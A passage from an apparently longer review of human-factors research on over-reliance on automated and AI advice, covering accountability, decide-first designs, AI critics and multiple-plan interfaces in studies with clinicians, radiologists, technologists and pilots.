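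Changing how responsible people feel and measuring how much they check is more informative. The responsibility text in the hiring experiment made people report feeling more responsible, but did not detectably increase checking. Wilkins found the reverse in a computer game that 40 people played with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the researcher told the others that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. Wilkins tested eleven measures, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and sharing resources is not the same as checking a plan. Still, accountability may change behaviour without changing any feeling that people can report.

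A better experiment would give people their instructions, ask how responsible they feel, then show them the plan and count the faults they find. Answering the question might make people more careful, so a comparison group should skip it. If an instruction raised the early rating and led people to find more faults, and if those whose rating rose most found the most faults, felt responsibility would be a plausible cause. If the rating fell only after people had seen a fluent, detailed plan, the plan itself would be the more likely cause.

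### Signatures, instructions and having to explain

A sign-off box, which a reviewer ticks to confirm that they have checked a plan, records who approved it but adds nothing to what the reviewer knows. Two conditions in Skitka's crew experiment resemble this. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it did not reduce errors. People told in training that they must verify the instructions followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 for people with ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

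Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them worked better. It reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed to 2.59, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. This result and the warning in the hiring experiment suggest that telling people how a machine fails affects their behaviour more than telling them the decision is theirs.

Signing off on a machine's plan may also become a habit at work. Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. A reviewer who has an hour to approve 40 plans will approve them all. The signature then mainly determines who gets blamed, and that person may have been able to do little about the error. In the second row of the table, a person performing as well as possible would have contributed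 12% of the decision. Holding that person answerable for every error would not improve their judgment, and it might encourage them to overrule the machine when they should not.

More evidence supports requiring people to explain themselves, but what they must explain matters. They can be held accountable for the outcome, meaning whether the decision was right, or for the process, meaning how they reached it. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which only responsibility for the process improved performance, and offer this as a possible reason for their own result. RSM (2020), a Dutch business school, describes an eye-tracking study of how managers evaluate performance, in which accountability for the process led to better decisions on average. A diagram linking causes to effects greatly improved the decisions of managers who were not accountable for their process, but gave no further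 help to those who were. Making the evidence easier to understand may therefore partly substitute for process accountability.

The flight experiment in 2000 seems to contradict this, because accuracy and overall performance are outcomes. Forecasters, too, have improved more over several months when they answered for their accuracy than when they answered for their reasoning. One possible explanation is that answering for outcomes helps when careful work reliably produces a right answer that someone will see. In the simulated flight, the gauges were always correct, so anyone who looked at them could be right. In hiring, a careful recruiter may choose someone who leaves after a month, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Outcomes are therefore a poor guide to the quality of a review, and an employer would do better to ask what the recruiter looked at and why.

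Reviewers who are held accountable for their process can also follow it just for show. If they have to show which pages they opened, they may open them without reading. It would be more demanding to ask what evidence would have led them to reject the plan, and whether they looked for it.

Wilkins also cites a review of research on accountability between people, in which the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience. Reviewers at a company that bought an AI system to speed up approvals rarely meet the second condition, because they can guess that their managers want them to agree with the system. They can also easily defend an approval by saying that the system recommended it. The company could require them to justify each approval without mentioning the recommendation, so that they had to rely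 on the evidence. That might make agreeing with the machine less appealing even if nobody felt more responsible. But writing justifications takes time, and a reviewer in a hurry might ask the same machine to write them.

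## Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The most widely proposed remedy for these problems is to delay showing people the machine's answer. This is one of a group of interface rules called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can take the answer. Doctors used rules like these before AI, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before settling on a diagnosis.

There are three common ways to encourage people to decide before they see the machine's answer. They may have to record their own answer first, which they can change after seeing the machine's. The machine's answer may stay hidden until they ask for it, or it may appear only after a delay. Only the first method guarantees that people have an answer of their own. Someone who has to wait may think about something else, and someone who can ask for the machine's answer may ask at once, as some of Layton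 and colleagues' pilots did.

### Choosing ingredients with an unreliable AI

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared all three forms. The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and proposed replacing something else.

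Each participant worked with two of the six designs. One had no AI, and two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other three, called forcing functions, showed the AI's answer on request, after the participant had given their own, or after 30 seconds. The table combines the two immediate designs into one group and the three forcing functions into another.

| | No AI | Answer at once | Forcing functions |
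|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient instead | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

A wrong suggestion shown at once lowered accuracy by 41 points, and the forcing functions recovered 19 of them. But they didn't raise accuracy across all questions, so they must have cost something when the AI was right. The published averages imply that people given good advice found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing function. If q is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, forcing then raises accuracy when:

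q × 19 > (1 − q) × 5

This holds when q, the AI's error rate, is above about 21%, not far below the 25% in the experiment. If the error rate had been below about 21%, the same rules would have made people slightly less accurate. This threshold is rough because the published figures are rounded, and it applies only if all mistakes are equally bad. If accepting a bad answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, forcing is worthwhile once the AI is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time.

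Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing functions more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the designs that showed the answer at once. People who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. But people who distrust an AI would check it more under any design, so this correlation doesn't show that forcing makes a system unpopular. Liking averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not compare time across designs. The whole session of 26 questions took 15 minutes on average, about 35 seconds a question, so a 30-second wait was a heavy demand.

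They also worried that forcing might mostly help people who already enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, those people went from getting both choices right on 2% of questions to 11%, while the rest went from 3% to 6%. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The second group noticed the AI's mistake nearly as often as the first and may have been worse only at choosing a replacement.

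Forcing may not always help. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies have found that forcing functions made automation bias worse.

### Radiologists who kept their first diagnosis

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied experts doing something close to their normal work. Each of the 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red flag beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this information along with the image. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise. The correct answers came from the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

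| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists rarely disagree. The differences are small and, with so few radiologists, could be due to chance. If the differences are real, deciding first raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, but this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

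The radiologists' decisions around the 60% threshold are better evidence that the AI swayed them. The AI flagged findings it rated at 61% but not those it rated at 59%, although its confidence in them was almost the same. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a radiologist marking the finding as present by 24 percentage points when the AI's answer appeared at once, but by only 11 when the radiologist had decided first. This jump looks like anchoring, because the radiologists could see the confidence figure in both cases and the flag added almost no information.

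A narrower search could also produce this result. Every answer on the form started as "no", so a radiologist who never considered a finding recorded it as absent. Red triangles would lead radiologists to look for the flagged findings among the 33, but would be less useful to those who had already gone through the whole list. This also fits the small effect of seeing flags at once on critical findings, which radiologists presumably look for anyway. When the AI flagged a critical finding, 67% of those who saw the flag at once marked it as present, compared with 65% of those who decided first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

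The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses and only 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Whether this was good judgment depends on who was right when they disagreed, which the published figures allow us to estimate. Each finding was either present or absent, so in every disagreement either the radiologist or the AI was right. Their final diagnoses differed from the AI's about 11% of the time, and the AI was more accurate by about four points (94% against 90%). If a is the share of all findings on which only the AI was right, and b the share on which only the radiologist was right:

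a + b = 11 and a − b = 4, so a = 7.5 and b = 3.5

The AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so keeping the first diagnosis was usually a mistake, at least judged by the majority view. The rule protected these radiologists from the AI's mistakes mainly by making them ignore its advice.

Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists who decided first to take longer than the others, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image. Those who decided first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 from the others. The lower rating makes sense, since they had finished their diagnosis before the AI's advice appeared. Using the advice would have taken the extra effort of reopening that diagnosis.

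Other physicians have made better use of advice given after they had reached their own diagnosis. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses, found that they did best when the AI's advice followed their own diagnosis, next best when it came with the clinical information, and worst without advice. The physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and better distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them, which the radiologists mostly rejected.

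*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes another option, in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a human approves the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this did better than giving people an AI's advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin toss. The paper attributes the result to people not distinguishing good advice from bad well enough and relying on advice too little overall.

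### A language model as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if clinicians judge a case before or after seeing a language model's answer. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, clinicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A version of GPT-4 with custom instructions analysed the same cases and compared its view with the clinician's, including criticisms of each diagnosis.

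One group of 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using only conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing where each came from.

Clinicians averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when they decided before seeing its answer and 85% when they saw its answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders had a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The trial had too few cases to detect a difference much smaller than ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. They also took less time, averaging 631 seconds a case compared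 with 688, though this difference could be due to chance.

Unlike the radiologists, the clinicians who decided first revised their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI may have been easier to learn from because it set out where its view differed from theirs, while each radiologist had to go back over a form with 33 findings. Some of the gain from 75% to 82% may also have come from simply looking at the case again, since no group did so without the AI.

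Similar scores in both orders don't show that the clinicians avoided anchoring on the AI. The AI scored about 12 points higher than clinicians working without it, so a pull towards its answers could have raised their average score even if it was stronger than the evidence justified. The trial does suggest that, with an AI this good on cases like these, deciding first brings little or no gain in accuracy. To test for anchoring, a trial would need to plant errors in the AI's analysis, as the trial in Pakistan did, and also vary the order. If clinicians did worse on the cases with errors when they saw the AI's analysis first, anchoring would be a plausible cause.

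Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer influenced the AI. Clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the instructions told the model to make its own analysis before considering them. To check whether it had, the researchers compared the model's analyses with clinicians' first answers to the same cases. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the analyses when the model had been given them, and in 3% when it had not. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The check covered 29 analyses from each group and only two of the six cases, and another language model judged which items matched, but the difference between 48% and 3% is too large to put down to chance.

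Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that telling a model to ignore something in its input can't fully work. The usual kind of language model computes each word from all the text before it, and they present a proof that an earlier number must therefore affect the model's estimate. The proof doesn't settle how large the effect is in practice, so their tests are more informative. Across 12 models, an irrelevant number early in the prompt shifted the estimates. Those models date from around 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

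An AI that repeats a clinician's view is worse than no second opinion if the clinician believes it is independent. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the clinician is right 75% of the time and that an independent AI is right 85% of the time. When they agree, they are right with probability:

(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 94%

If the AI copies the clinician's answer, the two always agree but are right only 75% of the time. A clinician who takes that agreement as confirmation will be much too confident. Having the AI analyse the case in a separate conversation, before anyone gives it the clinician's answer, would avoid this.

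### Summaries before or after the reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the order of presentation outside medicine, using Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews. Their 278 participants considered buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, they first saw the seller's description, then rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. Half of the participants then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Both groups repeated the ratings after each step. The researchers edited the summaries so that a positive and a negative version covered the same features, and chose positive or negative reviews to match or contradict them.

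A summary shown before the reviews moved people's feelings about the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the summary. One shown after the reviews moved them by about 0.4. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison between the two sources in advance. Participants also underestimated the summaries. They ranked them as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but the summaries had moved their ratings more in about 28%.

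Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source comes first and that only reviews can then change their view. But if order were what mattered, the reviews should also have had more influence when they came first. People may instead use an AI summary mainly when they have nothing better, so that it adds little once they have read four customers' reviews.

Most of the order effect also came from negative summaries. According to the published model, a negative summary lowered the rating by about 1.5 points when it came first and 0.6 when it came second. A positive summary raised it by 0.3 when it came first and 0.2 when it came second. The sellers' descriptions may have already given people a good opinion, so a positive summary could not raise the rating much.

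The study also shows that recording an answer first is not enough to stop a summary from influencing people. Every participant rated the product before seeing either the summary or the reviews, yet the summary still changed the opinions of those who saw it first. It had less effect on people who had already read the reviews, which suggests that the evidence behind a first answer matters more than the act of giving one. A reviewer who writes down a five-second guess to get past the screen may therefore gain very little protection.

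### Taking the remedy apart

Deciding first stops the machine's answer from being the first thing a person sees, gives them a reason to search the evidence, and makes them produce an alternative. It also takes effort and makes the first answer their own, which may make them reluctant to abandon it. Because all of these change together, comparing people who decide first with people who see the machine's answer immediately can't show which change matters. The table lists comparisons that could separate these effects.

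| What deciding first changes | Comparison that would isolate it | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's answer no longer comes first | Show an answer before or after the evidence, and ask nobody for their own | With plain numbers, without an AI |
| The person has time to search | A delay with the evidence on the screen, or no delay | One small test |
| The person has an alternative | After the machine's answer appears, ask half for another option | Only a related test, with questions about a plan |
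| The person has more work | The same rule for people paid by the case or by the hour | None among these experiments |
| The first answer is the person's own | Start people from their own first answer or from a stranger's | None among these experiments |

Wu and colleagues made the first comparison, without an AI. They asked 289 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the length of the Nile, and showed each person a misleading figure either before or after some background information. Estimates were closer to the misleading figure when it came first. On an index where 0 is an estimate equal to the misleading figure and 1 is an estimate as far from it as the true value, the average was 0.51 when the figure came first and 0.68 when the background did. The published effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, but the published averages imply one closer to 0.8, so the size of the effect is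 uncertain. Nobody had to answer before seeing the misleading figure, so some of the benefit of deciding first may come from seeing the evidence first. Unlike these misleading figures, an AI's estimate usually deserves some weight.

The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave people time without requiring an answer. If it worked as well as recording an answer, time alone might account for the benefit. They found no significant difference between the forcing functions, but only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions. Judging from the published standard errors, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more between two forcing functions, and the whole benefit of forcing was 19 points. The delay could therefore account for all of the benefit or almost none of it. Also, nobody recorded whether people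 had an answer in mind while they waited.

A machine may help early on if it supplies evidence instead of an answer. *It Depends on the Timing* (2023) describes an online experiment in which teams had to make a decision about a new product, and each member knew only part of the relevant information. A chatbot gave them critical information in either the first or the second half of their discussion. Teams that received it earlier made better decisions. Withholding all of a machine's output until people have decided would therefore also withhold facts they need.

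Forcing people to think can help even after they have seen the machine's proposal. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted writing in which 214 people received an AI's plan for each task and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second had to answer questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both sets, and a control group answered neither.

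The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking both sets appeared no better and possibly worse. Participants nevertheless found the questions about changing a step more helpful. None of them wrote their own plan first, so at least some of the benefit of forcing doesn't depend on deciding before seeing the machine's answer. The assumptions may work as they did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface, by pointing people to facts they would not otherwise have checked.

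The radiologists' reluctance to revise is the best evidence that a first answer itself becomes an anchor, but saving effort would also explain it. To separate the two, an experimenter could collect everyone's first answers, then replace half of the participants' answers with a stranger's first answer to the same case. Both groups would then see the machine's answer and could revise the answer they held. If people abandoned a stranger's answer more readily than their own, ownership would be part of the problem. The strangers' answers would have to be about as accurate as the participants' own, or people might have good reason to abandon them. Both groups would also have to re-examine the evidence, so that those with a stranger's answer knew the case as well as the others did.

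The effort of deciding first matters more for plans than for most of these tasks. Recording whether an X-ray shows a finding takes a click, and a clinician can list three diagnoses in a few minutes. A dispatcher who has to draw a complete route before seeing the computer's has already done the work the computer was meant to save. Asking only for the most important choice, such as which side of the storm to pass, and the reason for it would take less effort. The dispatcher would still have to look at the weather and commit to a direction, but would not have to examine each leg, which is how the pilots who drew their own routes in Layton and colleagues' first case noticed the risk.

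## Machines that criticise or offer several plans

A critiquing system, like a rule that makes people decide first, has the person act before the machine does. The program comments on the person's work instead of proposing an answer. In another approach, the machine goes first but offers several plans, so the person has to choose between them.

### Identifying antibodies in a blood bank

Before a transfusion, medical technologists check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with test cells whose antigens (surface markers) they know, and record which cells react. If a cell carries an antigen and doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibody against it, so they can rule that antibody out. They then look for the antibody, or combination of antibodies, that explains the reactions.

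Rules like this are easy to program, but they can fail. Suppose that a weak antibody reacts with only four in five of the cells that carry its antigen, and that five of the test cells carry it. A program that rules out an antibody as soon as one such cell fails to react would wrongly rule this one out with probability:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A technologist who had asked the program to do this step would see a shorter list of candidates that omitted the right answer.

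*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; first published in 1996) reports a pilot study in which 32 certified technologists used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, in one of two roles. In the first, the system completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the second, the technologist did the whole analysis while the system checked it and criticised mistakes. Technologists made 29% more errors with the system in the first role.

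The study compared only the two roles, so it can't show that the automation induced these extra errors, as Guerlain and colleagues say it did. The same result means that technologists made about 22% fewer errors with the critic (1/1.29 ≈ 0.78), which may have caught mistakes that they would have made without any computer. The other system also gave less help than a machine that shows a complete plan, since it did only the parts that technologists requested.

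Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave the same four cases to two groups of technologists, one with a critic and one with no decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). In one case, where the program's knowledge was not fully adequate, that group showed only a trend towards better performance.

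That case is the most interesting because people who use a partly automated system often fail to recover when its reasoning is faulty. Technologists with the critic did at least as well as those without it. A trend in one case is weak evidence of a benefit, but it makes serious harm unlikely. How the program fell short also matters, because a critic that misses a mistake leaves technologists roughly where they would have been alone, while one that flags a correct step as wrong may lead them to abandon it.

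The control group had no computer advice, so this trial doesn't show that a critic is better than a machine that proposes an answer. Showing that would take at least three groups working on the same cases, one with a critic, one with a machine that proposes answers, and one with no help. Some of the cases would have to be beyond the knowledge of both programs.

### What the critic changes

With a critic, the technologist starts with the test results rather than a conclusion. To rule out an antibody, she has to find a cell that carries the antigen and did not react. When the program objects to a step, she has just done it and knows why, so she can look at that cell again and decide whether the objection is right. Guerlain and colleagues explain their result by saying that users who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

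The timing of the comments may matter too. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing an AI's answer changed fewer than 1% of their findings, perhaps partly because they had to go back over a finished form. When a machine points out a mistake during the analysis, the person has only one small correction to make and has not yet built anything on the mistake.

The critic therefore acts on several of the five explanations at once. The machine gives no answer at the start that could act as an anchor, although the person's own first idea may still be one. The person has to search the evidence to reach an answer, and should feel responsible for an answer they worked out themselves. A critic that flags only mistakes does not address satisficing, because it gives no feedback on a plan that is sound but mediocre. This doesn't matter for antibodies, where the answer is right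 or wrong, but a flight route can be safe and still take an hour longer than necessary.

Critics do nothing to make the work easier, and they give people who want to save effort a new way to do so. Someone who expects the program to catch mistakes may take less care. A simple sum shows how much this could cost:

final accuracy = h × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × s

Here h is the share of cases the person gets right before any comment, s is the share of their wrong answers that the critic leads them to correct, and f is the share of their right answers that it leads them to change to wrong ones. Suppose that h is 70% without a critic, s is 50% and f is 3%. If people work as carefully as before, the critic raises accuracy to about 83%. If they take less care and h falls to 60%, accuracy is still 78%. But on cases where the critic catches no errors, accuracy drops to 58%, below the 70% they would have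 managed alone. In this example, people who take less care are still more accurate overall than they would be alone, as long as such cases make up less than about 41% of the total.

The loss can be larger, as it was for medical students who prescribed with computer alerts. Those alerts were a form of criticism, because they appeared after the student had entered a medicine, yet wrong alerts raised the rate of dangerous prescriptions by 29 percentage points. The most likely reason for the contrast with the blood bank is that the students could enter medicines from a list without forming a view on any of them, while the technologists had to reason about the reactions to reach a diagnosis. If this is right, a program that criticises plans will protect people much less when they have merely copied a plan in than when they have had to work it out themselves.

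### Several plans at once

People who are offered two plans have to compare them, at least briefly, whereas they can approve a single acceptable plan without asking whether there is a better one. Layton and colleagues suggested that a flight-planning computer could show the best route on each side of a storm. They thought pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose, and might ask which route would be better if the forecast was wrong.

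They called this speculation, and they also saw a risk that pilots would fixate on the computer's routes and so miss a better one it had not found, or fail to notice that one of its routes was poor.

Their own experiment gives another reason for doubt. Most of the pilots who automatically received the dangerous eastern route also examined an alternative, but several rejected the western route because of a single stretch of turbulence. The computer could have drawn a western route with only light turbulence, and some of these pilots might have kept it. But a pilot can still reject a route for one fault when the computer has drawn it.

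Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer could warn pilots when a route might pass too close to a developing storm, or not show such a route at all. This would cover what the pilots failed to consider, but only if the designer had foreseen the problem. They proposed a map on which pilots set limits, such as light turbulence at most, and the computer dims every airway that exceeds them. This would make it easier for pilots to draw a route without the computer proposing one.

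Offering several plans may also fit badly with how experts decide. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues describe the recognition-primed decision model, in which experts think of one option that seems right for the situation, run through it in their minds, and look for another only if they find a shortcoming. An expert who works this way may treat the top plan on a list as their first idea and never consider the rest.

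The plans also need to fail for different reasons. Suppose each plan has a 20% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three plans on a list are bad is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If half of that 20% comes from an assumption that all three plans share, such as treating a forecast as certain, the chance rises to about 10%. Comparing the plans would not reveal the shared fault.

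Offering several plans therefore mainly affects satisficing. It widens the search for evidence only if the plans lead people to different facts, and it weakens anchoring only if the plans differ enough to pull people's judgements in different directions. Choosing one plan out of three might make people feel more responsible than approving a single plan, but that is a guess. Offering several plans makes things worse for people who want to save effort, because there is more to read and it is easy to take the plan at the top.

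No experiment seems to have given some people one machine plan and others several while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could show one group a single plan, a second group three plans in a ranked list, and a third group the same three in random order. Some sets should contain no good plan, to see whether people reject them all.

### Plans from two models

Software developers have started comparing plans. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments, in which developers described how they supervise coding agents. One developer asked two models to write plans from similar prompts, had each take good ideas from the other, then let the better one merge the two plans and the other check the result. Another had Claude write a plan and Codex criticise it, and let the two go back and forth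 until they agreed.

Park and colleagues report that developers use disagreement between models to expose gaps and weak assumptions. This is based on the developers' own accounts, and nobody measured whether the final plans were better or whether developers were better at judging them. The researchers also chose the threads in which a language model had found the most passages about supervision, so the developers in them are probably more careful than most.

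In both arrangements, the models resolve their disagreement before the developer sees the result, so the developer reads a single complete plan, as they would with one model. The plan may well be better, but the developer is no better able to judge it. They may even be less able to, because another model's review gives them a reason to think someone has already checked the plan. If the models share a blind spot, their agreement will not reveal it. A developer who wants help with their own judgment would do better to read the two plans before they are merged, starting with the points where they differ.

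Some developers have a model criticise their work. One drafted a plan, then had an AI test it for gaps. Another described a feature and had the agent question them until it fully understood what they wanted. These habits resemble the blood-bank critic more closely, since the developer has a draft or an idea before the machine comments.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

A machine can also support people's reasoning without criticising it or proposing an answer. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. In a simulator, each pilot faced three events that made it impossible or unwise to continue to the planned airport, and had to choose a different airport.

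All the pilots had a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports, showing the weather, the runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Zhang and colleagues presented the events in the same order to everyone, but gave each group of eight pilots a different version of the system. One group had only the map and table. For another, the system ranked the airports once the emergency began and recommended up to three. For a third, it highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, both in normal flight and during the emergency, but made no recommendations. The last group had these highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

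A power cut that closed Hamburg about an hour before the pilots were due to land there tested their judgment. The system ranked Hanover, the usual alternative, first. But every other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. The system had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it considered only what its table showed. Berlin was a good choice, but the system did not recommend it because the weather there was slightly worse. The table shows how many pilots, out of eight, made each choice.

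| | Map and table only | Recommendations | Hints | Hints, then recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The difference between six pilots and one is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test). The result for Berlin is even clearer. Seven of the eight pilots without AI help chose it, and none of the eight who received recommendations alone did. Layton and colleagues had warned of this fixation on the options offered, although the experiment can't show whether a single recommendation would have had the same effect.

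The third airport on the list of recommendations was Düsseldorf, which the pilots' company would have accepted. Only one pilot in each of the two groups with recommendations went there, so offering three airports did little good when one of them was ranked first.

Satisficing explains this only in part. All eight pilots in the recommendation group considered airports of their own, for example by asking what the company preferred, and six still chose Hanover. Two of the eight checked their own options first, found none satisfactory and fell back on the recommendation, much as several of Layton and colleagues' pilots had done. The two who avoided Hanover were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and reasoned on their own. That fits the idea that the recommendations narrowed the pilots' thinking to what the system had considered, though pilots who ignore advice may simply be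 more independent.

The hints worked less well than intended. Although they named no airport, four of the eight pilots who had them chose Hanover, and the difference from the group with recommendations could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Part of the reason was that the system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots who had only the plain table also noticed the wet runway but dismissed it as unimportant, whereas several of those who saw it in red found it hard to ignore even though they judged it harmless. A hint can therefore pull people towards an option without recommending it, by making the others look bad.

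Combining hints with recommendations produced three Hanover choices, and as many pilots thought of the traffic as in the group without AI. That looks promising, but the difference between three and six could also be due to chance (p = 0.31). Zhang and colleagues expected the hints to help pilots form their own plan before any recommendation appeared. This seems to have worked when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Several pilots with hints had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, and used the recommendation only to confirm it. The hints worked less well for Hamburg, because pilots had prepared for an emergency requiring a quick landing, not for a closed airport.

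Recommendations also did not make pilots decide faster than hints did. When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than pilots with only the table, those with hints 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. The differences among the three groups with AI were not significant. Timing started when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out any thinking the hints had prompted earlier in the flight.

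The hints act mostly on effort and search. They bring the relevant facts together and mark the ones that may matter, and 30 of the 32 pilots said the quick overview was the system's main value. But the plain table also provided that overview, and the pilots who had only the table made the fewest poor choices. The hints leave the decision with the pilots, which should help them feel responsible for it, although nobody measured this. The hints can't widen a search beyond the facts in the system, and the red mark on Berlin's runway shows that they don't remove anchoring.

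Recommendations can work more like criticism if people can change the criteria behind them. Pilots could do this with a system that ranked airports, and some did when the airport they favoured was missing from the ranking. Those who got the ranking to match their choice took this as confirmation, but it was weak evidence because they had adjusted the criteria until it matched. One pilot could not get a match and considered the decision further.

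Several pilots suggested improvements to the system. Some wanted to see recommendations only after they had decided. Others wanted to enter their criteria first and have the system suggest any they had forgotten, which would make it a critic of their reasoning. Such a system would still not have shown the traffic at Hanover, because nobody had given it that information, but it would not have put Hanover at the top of a list before the pilot had thought about where other planes would land.
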